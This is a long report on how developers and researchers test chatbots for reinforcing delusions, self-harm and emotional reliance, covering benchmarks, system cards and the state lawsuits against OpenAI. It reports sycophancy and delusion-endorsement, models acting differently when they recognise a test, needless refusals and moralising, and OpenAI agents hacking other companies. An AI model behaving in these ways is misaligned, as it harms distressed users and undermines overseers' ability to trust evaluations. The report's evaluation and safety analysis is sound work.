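The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 up to 400 of the messages that came before each window. With 350 extra messages, it failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of replies, compared with 30.0% without them. Both figures may overstate how often it failed when it mattered, because the test scores every reply in a window, including some that may not have called for discouragement. Differences between the conversations may also explain part of the increase, because the 41.1% comes only from those with at least 350 earlier messages, while the 30.0% comes from all of them. But other behaviours changed too. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers accounted for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way.

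This seems to conflict with the CUNY study, in which GPT-5.2 became safer with more history, but the two studies started from different points. GPT-5.2 improved between no history and 50 turns that revealed Lee's illness, and changed little after that. In DelusionEval, most replies already had some of the window as context, so the extra messages may have added less information about the danger and more examples of a chatbot playing along. Testers need to try several conversation lengths, because a model may become safer over the first 50 messages and less safe over the next 300.

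#### Why the test could underestimate harm

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies for which the researchers could identify the model. When they tested it again on the same histories, it showed the four delusional behaviours in 50.3% of replies, compared with 86.2% in the original logs. Much of this gap arises because the researchers chose windows in which the original replies often showed these behaviours. Replies vary by chance, so even the same model would probably show the behaviours less often when tested again.

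The product may account for some of the rest. The people in the logs used chatbots with system prompts, sometimes memory, and perhaps a different version of GPT-4o, none of which the replay reproduces. Moore and colleagues conclude that their test may underestimate how often these behaviours occur in some real products.

The test could also overestimate harm because it places a model in the middle of a conversation that another chatbot has already led astray. A careful model might never have let the conversation reach that point. Since the test discards each reply, it can't show whether a good one would have changed what the user wrote next. A simulated user can respond to a good reply, so the two methods complement each other.

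### Do simulated users behave like people?

Testers usually ask experts whether the simulated user seems real. In the SIM-VAIL study, 27 doctors judged 80% of messages to be broadly plausible or genuine and 1% to be clearly artificial. They saw only one message and one reply at a time, so they could judge whether a person might write each message, but not whether a person with psychosis would go from the first message to the tenth in that way.

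*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) also compares simulated patients with their profiles on 26 characteristics, such as age and readiness to change. They matched well, and nine people with experience or knowledge of treating addiction rated the patients' realism above the midpoint of the scale. The close match shows that a model can stick to a profile, which is necessary for a fair test, but a simulated patient can match its profile and still behave unlike any real patient.

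It isn't obvious how a simulated user should behave. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a mental health test for chatbots, points out that clinicians know how patients talk in therapy, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot. Simulated users may also reproduce stereotypes of mental illness. *PSI-Bench* (2026) compared simulated patients with depression to real ones and found differences that earlier work had largely missed. *SimAI* (2026), which describes a newer patient simulator, acknowledges that its safety findings are only as valid as the simulator.

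Some failures of realism are easy to see. In one test conversation, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then kept chatting from what it said was an ambulance and later a hospital. GPT-5 replied encouragingly throughout.

Basing simulated users' profiles on real people helps. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses 30 simulated users drawn from 40 documented cases, though each follows one of three simplified paths of growing distress. Comparing simulated conversations with real logs would be better, for instance by measuring how often users in each express doubt, change the subject or leave for a day. Testers could also check whether simulation and replay rank models in the same order.

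So far the rankings agree fairly well. A Grok model had the worst average in SIM-VAIL and in the CUNY study, and endorsed delusions most often among the new models in DelusionEval. GPT-5 or one of its successors did better than GPT-4o in all three. The studies used different users, histories and graders, so a flaw in one method is unlikely to have produced these results. The scores themselves are much less certain, because they depend on how hard the testers tried to make the models fail.

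### How reliable are the scores?

Experts often disagree about whether a reply is good. When psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses for OpenAI, they agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance. Two clinicians who each approved responses at random would agree 50% of the time if they approved half of them, and 68% of the time if they approved 80%. An agreement of 74% could therefore be moderately good or only slightly better than chance, depending on what share of responses the clinicians approved.

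The doctors in the Weilnhammer study also agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 between two doctors' ratings of the same reply. The automated grader's correlation with a single doctor was slightly higher, at 0.49. The researchers conclude that the grader is at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgment. That conclusion is reasonable for these doctors, but none of those who named a specialty was a psychiatrist.

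The correlation of 0.49 is also better than it looks. If doctors' ratings contain a lot of random variation, even a perfect grader can't match one doctor closely. If the doctors' errors are independent, as is usually assumed, a perfect grader's correlation with a single doctor would be √0.41, or about 0.64.

Using more raters reduces this random variation. By the standard formula, averaging the scores of five doctors would raise the reliability from 0.41 to about 0.78. Clear criteria and training also help. The coders in the CUNY study practised on 32 replies and discussed their differences before fixing the definitions, and their agreement on a comparable measure reached 0.86. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes a similar method for psychosis, in which researchers wrote criteria with clinicians, then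 built a set of responses with agreed human scores to check automated graders against.

Some qualities remain hard to score automatically. In *Lost in Delusion*, automated graders agreed well with people on safety (0.72 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on empathy (0.31 to 0.55). A developer could therefore rely on such a grader to catch replies that endorse a delusion, but would need people to judge whether a safe reply was also empathetic.

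Automated graders can favour their own writing. Weilnhammer and colleagues had four models grade conversations that included their own, and each gave its own replies lower scores for concerning behaviour than the other graders did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first in a test where Claude models played the users and did the grading. When GPT-5 took over both roles, Claude's score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.02 to 1.9. That is still below GPT-5's 3.02, which the researchers say rules out favouritism as the reason for Claude's lead. But GPT-5's score came from the original test with the Claude grader, so the two are not directly comparable. Stronger evidence against favouritism is that GPT-5.2 rescored all 810 conversations with very similar results overall (a correlation of 0.91). The simplest remedy is to use graders from several companies and leave out the one under test.

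A test that counts only dangerous replies will give a good score to a useless model. For example, a model could easily avoid endorsing delusions by sending everyone who mentions simulated worlds to a psychiatrist, including philosophy students and novelists. SIM-VAIL partly guards against this by scoring stigma and dismissiveness. Testers could add simulated users whose strange ideas are harmless or whose suspicions are correct, and mark the model down for treating them as ill.

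### The tested model and the product people use

Nearly all of these tests reach models through the API. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) checked whether this gives the same results as the ChatGPT website. They used 14 of the Spiral-Bench prompts and had the language model Kimi K2 play the user for 20 turns. Research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand, and the team ran the same scenarios through the API versions that OpenAI provides for evaluating ChatGPT's models. Testing two models both ways produced 56 conversations.

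Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, as it did on the website. It referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website, but the difference was smaller. A tester therefore can't correct API results by assuming that the website is always safer or always less safe. Each condition had only 14 conversations, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The researchers also used temporary chats without memory, a feature that may make delusions worse.

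The averages also hid different patterns over time. On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often. GPT-4o did so most often at the fourth turn and less after that, while GPT-5 did so increasingly often as the conversation became more worrying, which is what a person sinking into a delusion needs. In the invented example of the white van, the scores were 1, 4, 7 and 9. A model that scored 9, 7, 4 and 1 would have the same average, but it would have recovered from a bad start and ended by giving good advice. Reporting the score for each turn would show this difference without any extra tests.

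Results can also go out of date without warning. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API tests of GPT-5 from early October 2025 with Spiral-Bench results from mid-August. In August, harmful behaviours were about ten times as common as helpful ones, but by October helpful behaviours were far more common. The API version had the same name both times. OpenAI announced in October that it had retrained GPT-5 to respond better to distress, which probably explains the change. An unannounced update could just as easily make a model worse.

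Outside testers could check their API results by regularly running a small set of conversations on the website. Kirgis and colleagues want companies to offer API versions that match the consumer product as closely as possible. Developers themselves can test the complete product before release, with its system prompt and filters and with months of invented memories.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that can distinguish a test from real use might behave better in the test, just as a driver may slow down only near speed cameras. The model could learn this from training on conversations that resemble tests, even if nobody intended it.

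Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) reports that the model mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Tests and real use also appear to be largely distinguishable from its internal representations, the patterns of activity inside the network. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on behaviour, but considers the trend "worthy of close observation". This finding covers behaviour in general, so the effect could be larger or smaller in conversations about delusions.

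Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a model recognised that it was being audited. This offers limited reassurance, because the Sonnet 5 result suggests that a model can internally register the difference between a test and real use without writing about it, and because the models in SIM-VAIL are older.

Using real conversations makes a test harder for a chatbot to recognise, but it may still do so. To protect the people in the logs, Moore and colleagues replaced names with invented full names, sometimes with professional titles. Few people address a chatbot lover by first name and surname, so the invented names may reveal the test. More natural names would be an easy improvement.

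Developers have two further ways to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. They can compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in similar conversations after release, using the same grader for both. They can also alter the model's internal activity directly with a steering vector, which the British attachment trial used to make a model warmer or colder. A developer could try to use one to weaken the model's internal representation of being tested. If the model then began to endorse delusions, its good score would have depended on recognising the test.

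### What happens to the person

None of these methods measures whether a chatbot changed anyone's beliefs or life. A simulated user has no real beliefs or relationships to harm, and the people whose logged conversations are replayed never see the new replies. *Lost in Delusion* acknowledges that it measures only how models respond, and that a study of real patients under clinical supervision would be needed to learn whether those responses make psychosis worse.

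This leaves some practical questions unanswered for developers. In the CUNY study, Claude and GPT-5.2 were about equally safe, but GPT-5.2 was kind, formal and reliant on lists, while Claude became warmer as the conversation grew more serious. Claude also scored highest for warmth among the models tested with the full conversation history. That warmth might make a frightened user more willing to call a doctor, or it might make him more attached to the chatbot. Nicholls and colleagues can't tell which, or how many users would follow the advice to seek help and how many would switch to a more agreeable chatbot.

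The same uncertainty applies to SIM-VAIL's finding that one calm reply improves the next five turns. Real users might feel relieved by that reply, or betrayed by a companion that had agreed with them the day before. Gemini's answer helped Allan Brooks give up his theory, but another user might have dismissed the same answer, and a grader would give it the same good score either way.

Nicholls and colleagues suggest studying users' chat logs and running low-risk experiments on how a chatbot's manner affects trust and belief in people who are not ill. Some weeks after a worrying conversation, a developer could also ask consenting users what they now believe, how they are sleeping and whether they have spoken to anyone else about it. Comparing their answers with the scores graders gave the chatbot's replies would show whether the graders are measuring something that matters to users.

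## What do developers test before release, and what do they find?

Before they release a model, OpenAI and Anthropic test it with much the same methods as outside researchers: simulated users, real conversations that the model continues, and automated graders. Both companies publish scores, but the tests consist largely of deliberately difficult cases, so the scores don't show how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use. The companies describe the tests but don't say what score counts as a pass.

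### OpenAI's tests for delusions and emotional reliance

In August 2025, OpenAI's standard safety tests covered self-harm but not delusions or emotional reliance. The company added a test for each that October, when it updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts.

In both tests, the model replies to a difficult conversation, and an automated grader compares the reply with OpenAI's policies. The score, which OpenAI calls "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that contain nothing the policies forbid. The emotional reliance policies deal with unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. The mental health test uses conversations in which the user shows signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the model before and after the update:

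| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm (intent) | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm (instructions) | 80.5% | 89.0% |

A reply can pass a test without being good. For example, a reply that gave only a helpline number would probably contain nothing forbidden, but it might leave a frightened user feeling dismissed.

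OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. The August model's 27.3% therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT gave forbidden replies to nearly three-quarters of users with delusions. If a model handles 950 of 1,000 conversations well and testers make a new test from the other 50, the model will score close to zero on that test, although it fails in only 5% of conversations.

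This way of choosing cases can also exaggerate progress, because a developer that knows where its model fails can train the next version on similar cases. On the mental health test, forbidden replies fell from 72.7% to 7.4%, a reduction of 90%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports two smaller reductions. The company estimated that, in real traffic, the update led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of its mental health guidelines. Experts who reviewed replies to challenging conversations found 39% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o.

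The three figures measure different things. A reply can fall short of the guidelines without containing anything forbidden, and the experts compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than the August version of GPT-5. The 65% figure best reflects what users experienced, but its accuracy depends on how well OpenAI's detection system finds these rare conversations.

### GPT-6 Astra and users under 18

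OpenAI still builds its tests from difficult real conversations. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the score is now the "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its words. Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every safety test. OpenAI runs these tests without ChatGPT's filters and other safeguards, so the results describe the model rather than the whole product. In its card for the August 2026 updates to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it tests safety at the lowest reasoning setting because most people use the model that way.

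One reply to a fixed conversation can't show whether a model would follow a user deeper into a delusion. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. The Astra card includes one such benchmark, with adversarial simulated users, and the October update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna adds another test, MentalHealthBench. OpenAI also tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI reports significant gains on all of these tests.

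The tests for users under 18, which date from August 2026, apply stricter rules than the adult tests. OpenAI trains the model to follow these rules when a user is known or predicted to be a minor. The model should not engage in romantic role-play with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. If a teenager seems to need support, it should encourage them to talk to a parent, teacher or other trusted person. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas tested: emotional reliance, self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

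OpenAI ran these tests with the protections for minors switched on. The results therefore show how the model responds to users classified as teenagers, but not how often ChatGPT misclassifies teenagers as adults and applies the adult rules to them.

Outside testers have been much more critical. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens extensively and found that it failed in five key areas. This is consistent with OpenAI's results, because a model can improve on its predecessor and still fall short of a child safety group's standards.

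### Carrying warnings from one conversation to the next

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT on Monday that he sees no reason to go on. On Thursday he opens a new conversation and asks how to find a good home for his dog. The request looks ordinary unless ChatGPT has some record of Monday's conversation.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a feature that keeps such a record. A model trained for the task writes "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT stores these notes separately from its ordinary memory for a limited time, and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

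OpenAI tested the summaries and related training on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within a single long conversation, the improvements were 50% and 16%, respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates with these figures, so the size of the improvements is hard to judge. For example, a 50% improvement on a starting rate of 40% would bring it to 60% if the figure is relative, or to 90% if it means percentage points.

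In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken summary could make ChatGPT wary of someone without good reason, such as a novelist who had discussed a character's suicide. But OpenAI found little sign of harm to everyday conversations, and users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

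The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. If someone develops a delusion over thirty separate conversations, ChatGPT gets no warning from the summaries, while its ordinary memory may carry the delusion from one conversation to the next.

### Anthropic's simulated conversations about suicide

For its multi-turn tests, Anthropic's policy experts write a description of a user, including what the person wants and how they will try to get it. A Claude model then plays that user. The model under test passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic reports these results for conversations about suicide and self-harm:

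| Model | On claude.ai | Through the API, without a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 100% | 58% (±14) |
| Fable 5.1 | 94% (±7) | 60% (±14) |
| Sonnet 5 | 90% (±6) | 63% (±10) |
| Opus 5 | 90% (±9) | 69% (±9) |

The margins of error are too wide to rank the models. A 14-point margin is about what a test of 50 conversations would give.

Fable 5.1 responded appropriately to 99.3% of single messages that might indicate risk when tested through the API. A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail. But if Fable 5.1 had an independent 99.3% chance of handling each message well, it would get through ten turns without a mistake 93% of the time, and it would take more than 70 turns for that figure to fall to 60%. The simulated conversations are therefore probably harder as well as longer, and a developer that tested only single messages would miss most of the problem.

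Many of the failures may have been fairly mild. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, or agreed too readily with a user's fears about seeking help. The same replies consistently also discouraged self-harm and directed the user to other people. The model had improved in other ways, and was more likely than Mythos 5 to ask directly whether someone was having suicidal thoughts.

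The scores can't show whether Claude has become safer over the longer term. In a December 2025 post on users' wellbeing, Anthropic reported a score of 86% for Claude Opus 4.5 on its multi-turn test, also without a system prompt. The 2026 scores are lower, but Anthropic revises its tests between releases, so the difference may reflect harder cases. After Fable 5.1, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later in September 2026, with mental health results it calls comparable to those of Opus 5, and published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that November.

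#### What the gap means for other companies

Claude.ai adds a system prompt with instructions for handling distress. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic added wording that steers the model away from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user does so first. The difference between 60% and 94% shows how much of the safety on claude.ai comes from the system prompt rather than the underlying model.

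A company that builds its own chatbot on Claude starts from the 60%. Adding instructions about distress to the system prompt might bring that figure close to 94%, while telling the model to play a devoted girlfriend who never criticises might lower it. Anthropic's two test conditions don't cover the girlfriend case. Anthropic applies some additional safeguards to API traffic, which this test leaves out, but it still encourages developers to add protections comparable to its own where users may be in distress.

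Doing so should lead to few refusals of harmless questions. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused 0.45% of harmless questions about suicide and self-harm, compared with none through the API. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, so other companies can copy the wording. But they would have to test it on their own products, because a prompt written for a general assistant may work differently alongside instructions to play a romantic character.

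### Continuing real conversations

In another test, Anthropic gives the model real conversations between users and older versions of Claude, which the users shared through the feedback button on claude.ai. The model must continue each conversation as if the earlier replies were its own. This measures whether the model can recover from bad earlier replies, but not how often it would give such replies itself.

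In the conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for the older Opus 4.1.

The scores for sycophancy were much lower. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. These figures understate how well the models did, because Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations without selecting those in which Claude had gone wrong, so some may have needed no correction. Still, Opus 4.5 did very well when a simulated user tested it for sycophancy, so a good score on that test didn't guarantee that it would push back in a real conversation already under way.

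### An audit of 4,100 sessions

Anthropic's broadest test is an automated audit. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic started from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most handwritten, and ran about 4,100 sessions. In each session, an investigator model tried to draw out bad behaviour. It could play the user, write the system prompt, make up tool results, or go back and try a different approach, so a single session might contain dozens of conversations. A judge model then scored the transcript on several dozen qualities, including sycophancy and "encouragement of user delusion", which Anthropic defines as extreme sycophancy involving a broader disconnection from reality.

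The judge scores nearly every transcript on every quality, even when the subject makes a failure unlikely. For example, a conversation about personal finance still gets a score for encouraging delusions. If 50 of the 4,100 sessions involved a delusional user, and a model got the worst score, 10, in all of them and the best score, 1, in the rest, its average would be 1.11. A low average therefore doesn't show that a model is safe with delusional users. Anthropic advises using the scores mainly to compare models, and it found Mythos 5.1 less sycophantic overall than earlier models.

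Anthropic lists several gaps in its testing. Most sessions are in English, simulated scenarios may not unfold as real ones would, and very long conversations get limited coverage. The last gap is particularly important for delusions, which can develop over thousands of messages. In separate multi-turn tests, reviewers noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation.

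### When a model corrects too much

A developer can reduce sycophancy by training a model to push back more often, but the model may then push back when it shouldn't. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which helps to explain its better score in continued conversations, but found that the pushback could feel excessive to users. It reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5 and thinks that is probably why that model scored lower. Anthropic sees a trade-off between friendliness and sycophancy, which fits the experiments in which training for warmth made models less accurate.

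In the audit of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic similarly found the model less sycophantic than Mythos 5, but also less warm, less fun and more of a "wet blanket", meaning it more often dismissed users' ideas or moralised.

Refusal tests don't catch lecturing, because a model can answer a question in full and still lecture the person who asked it. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 had the lowest refusal rate of the recent models for harmless requests on sensitive subjects, at 0.34%, compared with 0.59% for Fable 5 and 1.54% for Sonnet 5. OpenAI looks for both needless refusals and lecturing, and reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or to add needlessly judgmental caveats.

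I think developers should report these results next to their sycophancy scores. A page of warnings is bad advice for someone who asks for help planning an unusual career change, even if the model avoided flattery. A person in distress who finds a chatbot cold may switch to a more agreeable one, and none of these tests would detect the switch.

### Comparing the developers

Scores from different companies can't be ranked against each other. OpenAI's 92.6% for mental health is a share of replies, while Anthropic's 94% for suicide and self-harm is a share of whole conversations, and the two companies use different cases, criteria and graders. We can compare which harms they test for:

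| Harm | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs confirmed | Mental health tests, some with simulated users | Audit scores for sycophancy and encouraging delusions |
| Emotional reliance | Its own test, with stricter rules for minors | Reviewers' comments |
| Worse judgment about other people | No section in the Astra card | General audit scores, such as supporting the user's autonomy |
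| Persuasion toward falsehood | Tests of factual errors and of deception about coding and search | Audit scores for deceiving users, and a simulated influence campaign |
| Overcorrection | Refusals and judgmental caveats | Refusals, warmth and moralising |

Anthropic's evidence on emotional reliance is thin. Its reviewers noticed that, in conversations about disordered eating, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than Mythos 5 to promise that it would always be available or to present itself as a confidant. That is encouraging, but the card for Fable 5.1, a consumer product that people use for company and advice, has no section on reliance. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, but the Astra card's tests of safe replies, health and alignment include no section on sycophancy.

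Developers could compare their models directly if they used the same test. In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source version of its audit tool, and reported that its 4.5 models were less sycophantic on Petri than every other leading model the company tested that November. The result would be more convincing if someone outside Anthropic repeated it, because Anthropic designed both the test and the models that scored best.

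The outside studies described earlier offer the fairest comparison for Google, xAI and the makers of companion apps, because they tested every product the same way. xAI's Grok models generally did worst on delusions, and Google's Gemini models came between Grok and the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models. Companion apps differed widely in how they treated a user who said goodbye.

Google DeepMind's papers on manipulation and Meta's on sycophancy can improve later tests, but publishing a result doesn't commit a company to hold back a model that does badly.

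### Which results can stop a release?

A test is launch-blocking if failing it stops or delays a release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of Astra uses the word "blocking" for an alignment evaluation before internal use. The company introduced that evaluation before giving its staff wider access to Astra as a coding agent, so it has little to do with users' beliefs or relationships. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists three areas in which the company tracks dangerous capabilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

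It is less clear whether a bad result on OpenAI's mental health and emotional reliance tests could delay a release. OpenAI writes that it tests Astra without surrounding safeguards to ensure that its behaviour "meets our safety bar". After the GPT-4o update, it also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. Both suggest that a bad enough result could cause a delay. But OpenAI doesn't say where the bar is in its description of the tests, so an outsider can see that a score has improved but can't tell whether a lower one would have changed the decision.

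Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for catastrophic risks, and a separate framework covers manipulation. When the company found problems with users' wellbeing, it adjusted the product and went ahead with the release. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with this by updating the claude.ai system prompt. It did much the same with Fable 5.1. The 94% and 100% scores on claude.ai suggest that the approach works there, but other companies' products don't receive the updated prompt. The audit scores track progress from one model to the next, but their absolute values mean little, so Anthropic could hardly base a pass mark on them. It could still refuse to release a model that scored much worse than the last one.

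Some of the harms have no dedicated test in either company's card. Neither the Astra card nor the Fable 5.1 card has a section on advice about quarrels, though experiments have shown that a single conversation with an approving chatbot can make people less willing to apologise. The cards also have no section on how users might react to losing the model being replaced.

Developers test only indirectly whether chatbots persuade users of falsehoods. Anthropic's influence-campaign test covers deceiving strangers on social media, and its audit checks for intentional deception of users, but a chatbot can also mislead someone by making a confident mistake. Tests of factual accuracy come closer, but they use short questions that nobody has a stake in. The October 2025 update to GPT-5 greatly improved its mental health scores, but OpenAI found that on one such accuracy test the model answered 44%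 of questions correctly after the update, compared with 46% before it.

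## What do laws, regulators and courts demand before release?

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves which test results would stop a release. Forty-two attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, wrote to 13 companies on December 9, 2025, to ask for more outside control. Their letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2025) went to companies that make general assistants, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and to the makers of companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika.

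### The attorneys general's sixteen requests

The letter links chatbots to suicides, a murder, hospital stays for psychosis and other "delusional spirals". It partly blames training on users' ratings, citing Anthropic's early research on sycophancy and OpenAI's postmortem on GPT-4o. The attorneys general gave the companies until January 16, 2026 to commit to 16 changes, which included:

- testing models for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before offering them to the public, and releasing the results before each rollout
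- submitting to independent audits that state and federal regulators can review
- letting academics and civil society groups evaluate systems before release, and publish what they find without the company's approval
- logging incidents publicly, with a response within, for example, 24 hours for high-risk outputs, and telling users who were exposed to harmful ones
- recalling a product if the company can't stem its dangerous outputs.

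The attorneys general also wanted companies to train the people who rate responses to recognise sycophancy, to keep revenue goals out of safety decisions, and to tie executives' performance reviews to safety.

The letter requests "reasonable and appropriate" tests but doesn't specify a method, a conversation length or a pass mark. It also defines a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", including outputs in which the chatbot presents itself as human. Even a wrong date for a battle fits that definition, so a company that took it literally could spend its effort on trivial errors and neglect long conversations with users who are becoming ill. None of the 16 requests covers testing whether a model has become cold, preachy or too quick to refuse.

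The letter is not a law, but the attorneys general argued that existing laws already impose duties to warn users of risks, not to market defective products, not to deceive consumers and to protect children's privacy online. Inside Investigator reports that the letter became public around the time President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws but made an exception for child safety. General consumer protection law gave the states a way to act without passing new AI laws.

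The companies were to reply by email, so outsiders can't readily tell who agreed to what. OpenAI and Anthropic publish test results when they release major models, which meets part of one request. OpenAI's withdrawal of the April 2025 update was in effect a recall, though it came seven months before the letter. Recalling a chatbot can also distress users in a way that recalling most products doesn't, as the grief over GPT-4o showed.

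### The states sue OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint names Sam Altman as a defendant too and has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict product liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Florida wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. It has also asked the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

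On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits. Five of these states had signed the December letter. The eight states coordinated their suits, and large passages are identical, but each state sued in its own courts. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said suing separately lets each state use its own consumer fraud law (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

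The states' suits against OpenAI rest mainly on consumer protection laws. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) lists Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act and the Kansas Consumer Protection Act among them. Nebraska also invokes a law on the design of online services for children. Arizona challenges ChatGPT's design as well as its marketing, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*.

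#### What the states allege about testing

The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was harmful. They say the chatbot reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages suicide and violence. They also describe its sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways to build dependence and increase use.

According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states say OpenAI misled people into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints allege OpenAI rushed from one model to the next despite warnings from whistleblowers. The complaints also allege that OpenAI broke a promise to devote more computing power to safety research.

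OpenAI's postmortem on the April 2025 update supports the states' account of the company's testing at that time. The states may find it harder to show that OpenAI's testing is still inadequate, because it now covers delusions and emotional reliance. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the suits may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current product is safer.

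Some public statements go further than the evidence. OpenAI trains and tests its models on conversations about suicide, but Carolino quotes West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, as saying that "there are no guardrails for conversations about suicides". The dispute is over whether OpenAI's safeguards work well enough and whether the company has described them honestly.

A state can generally win a deception claim by showing that a company's statements were likely to mislead consumers, without proving that the chatbot made a particular person ill. This helps states because researchers have not yet established whether the chatbot caused the illness in most clinical cases. But a company can avoid such claims either by testing more or by promising less, so deception laws may lead to more cautious advertising without making the model any safer.

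#### What the states want, and OpenAI's answer

The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and stronger protections for users, and to impose penalties and damages. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want to restrict self-improving models until OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models, according to Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026). The proposed restriction and pause respond to the hacking of other companies by OpenAI agents in 2026. A pause on testing would do little for someone whose delusion is growing in a conversation with a model already on sale. California has also sued OpenAI, but its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable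 Relief* is about the hacking, not harmful conversations.

OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and models adapted to users' ages, but conceded that "no system can be perfect". It also said it wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". That is a fair objection to suing a single developer, especially since xAI's and Google's models did worse than OpenAI's newer ones in outside tests involving delusions. But OpenAI's statement mostly concerns children, and the states also accuse it of harming and deceiving adults.

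### Suits by users and families

*8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) unofficially counts about 80 suits against OpenAI, brought by states and by people who say its products injured them or their relatives. These cases have produced many allegations but very few findings.

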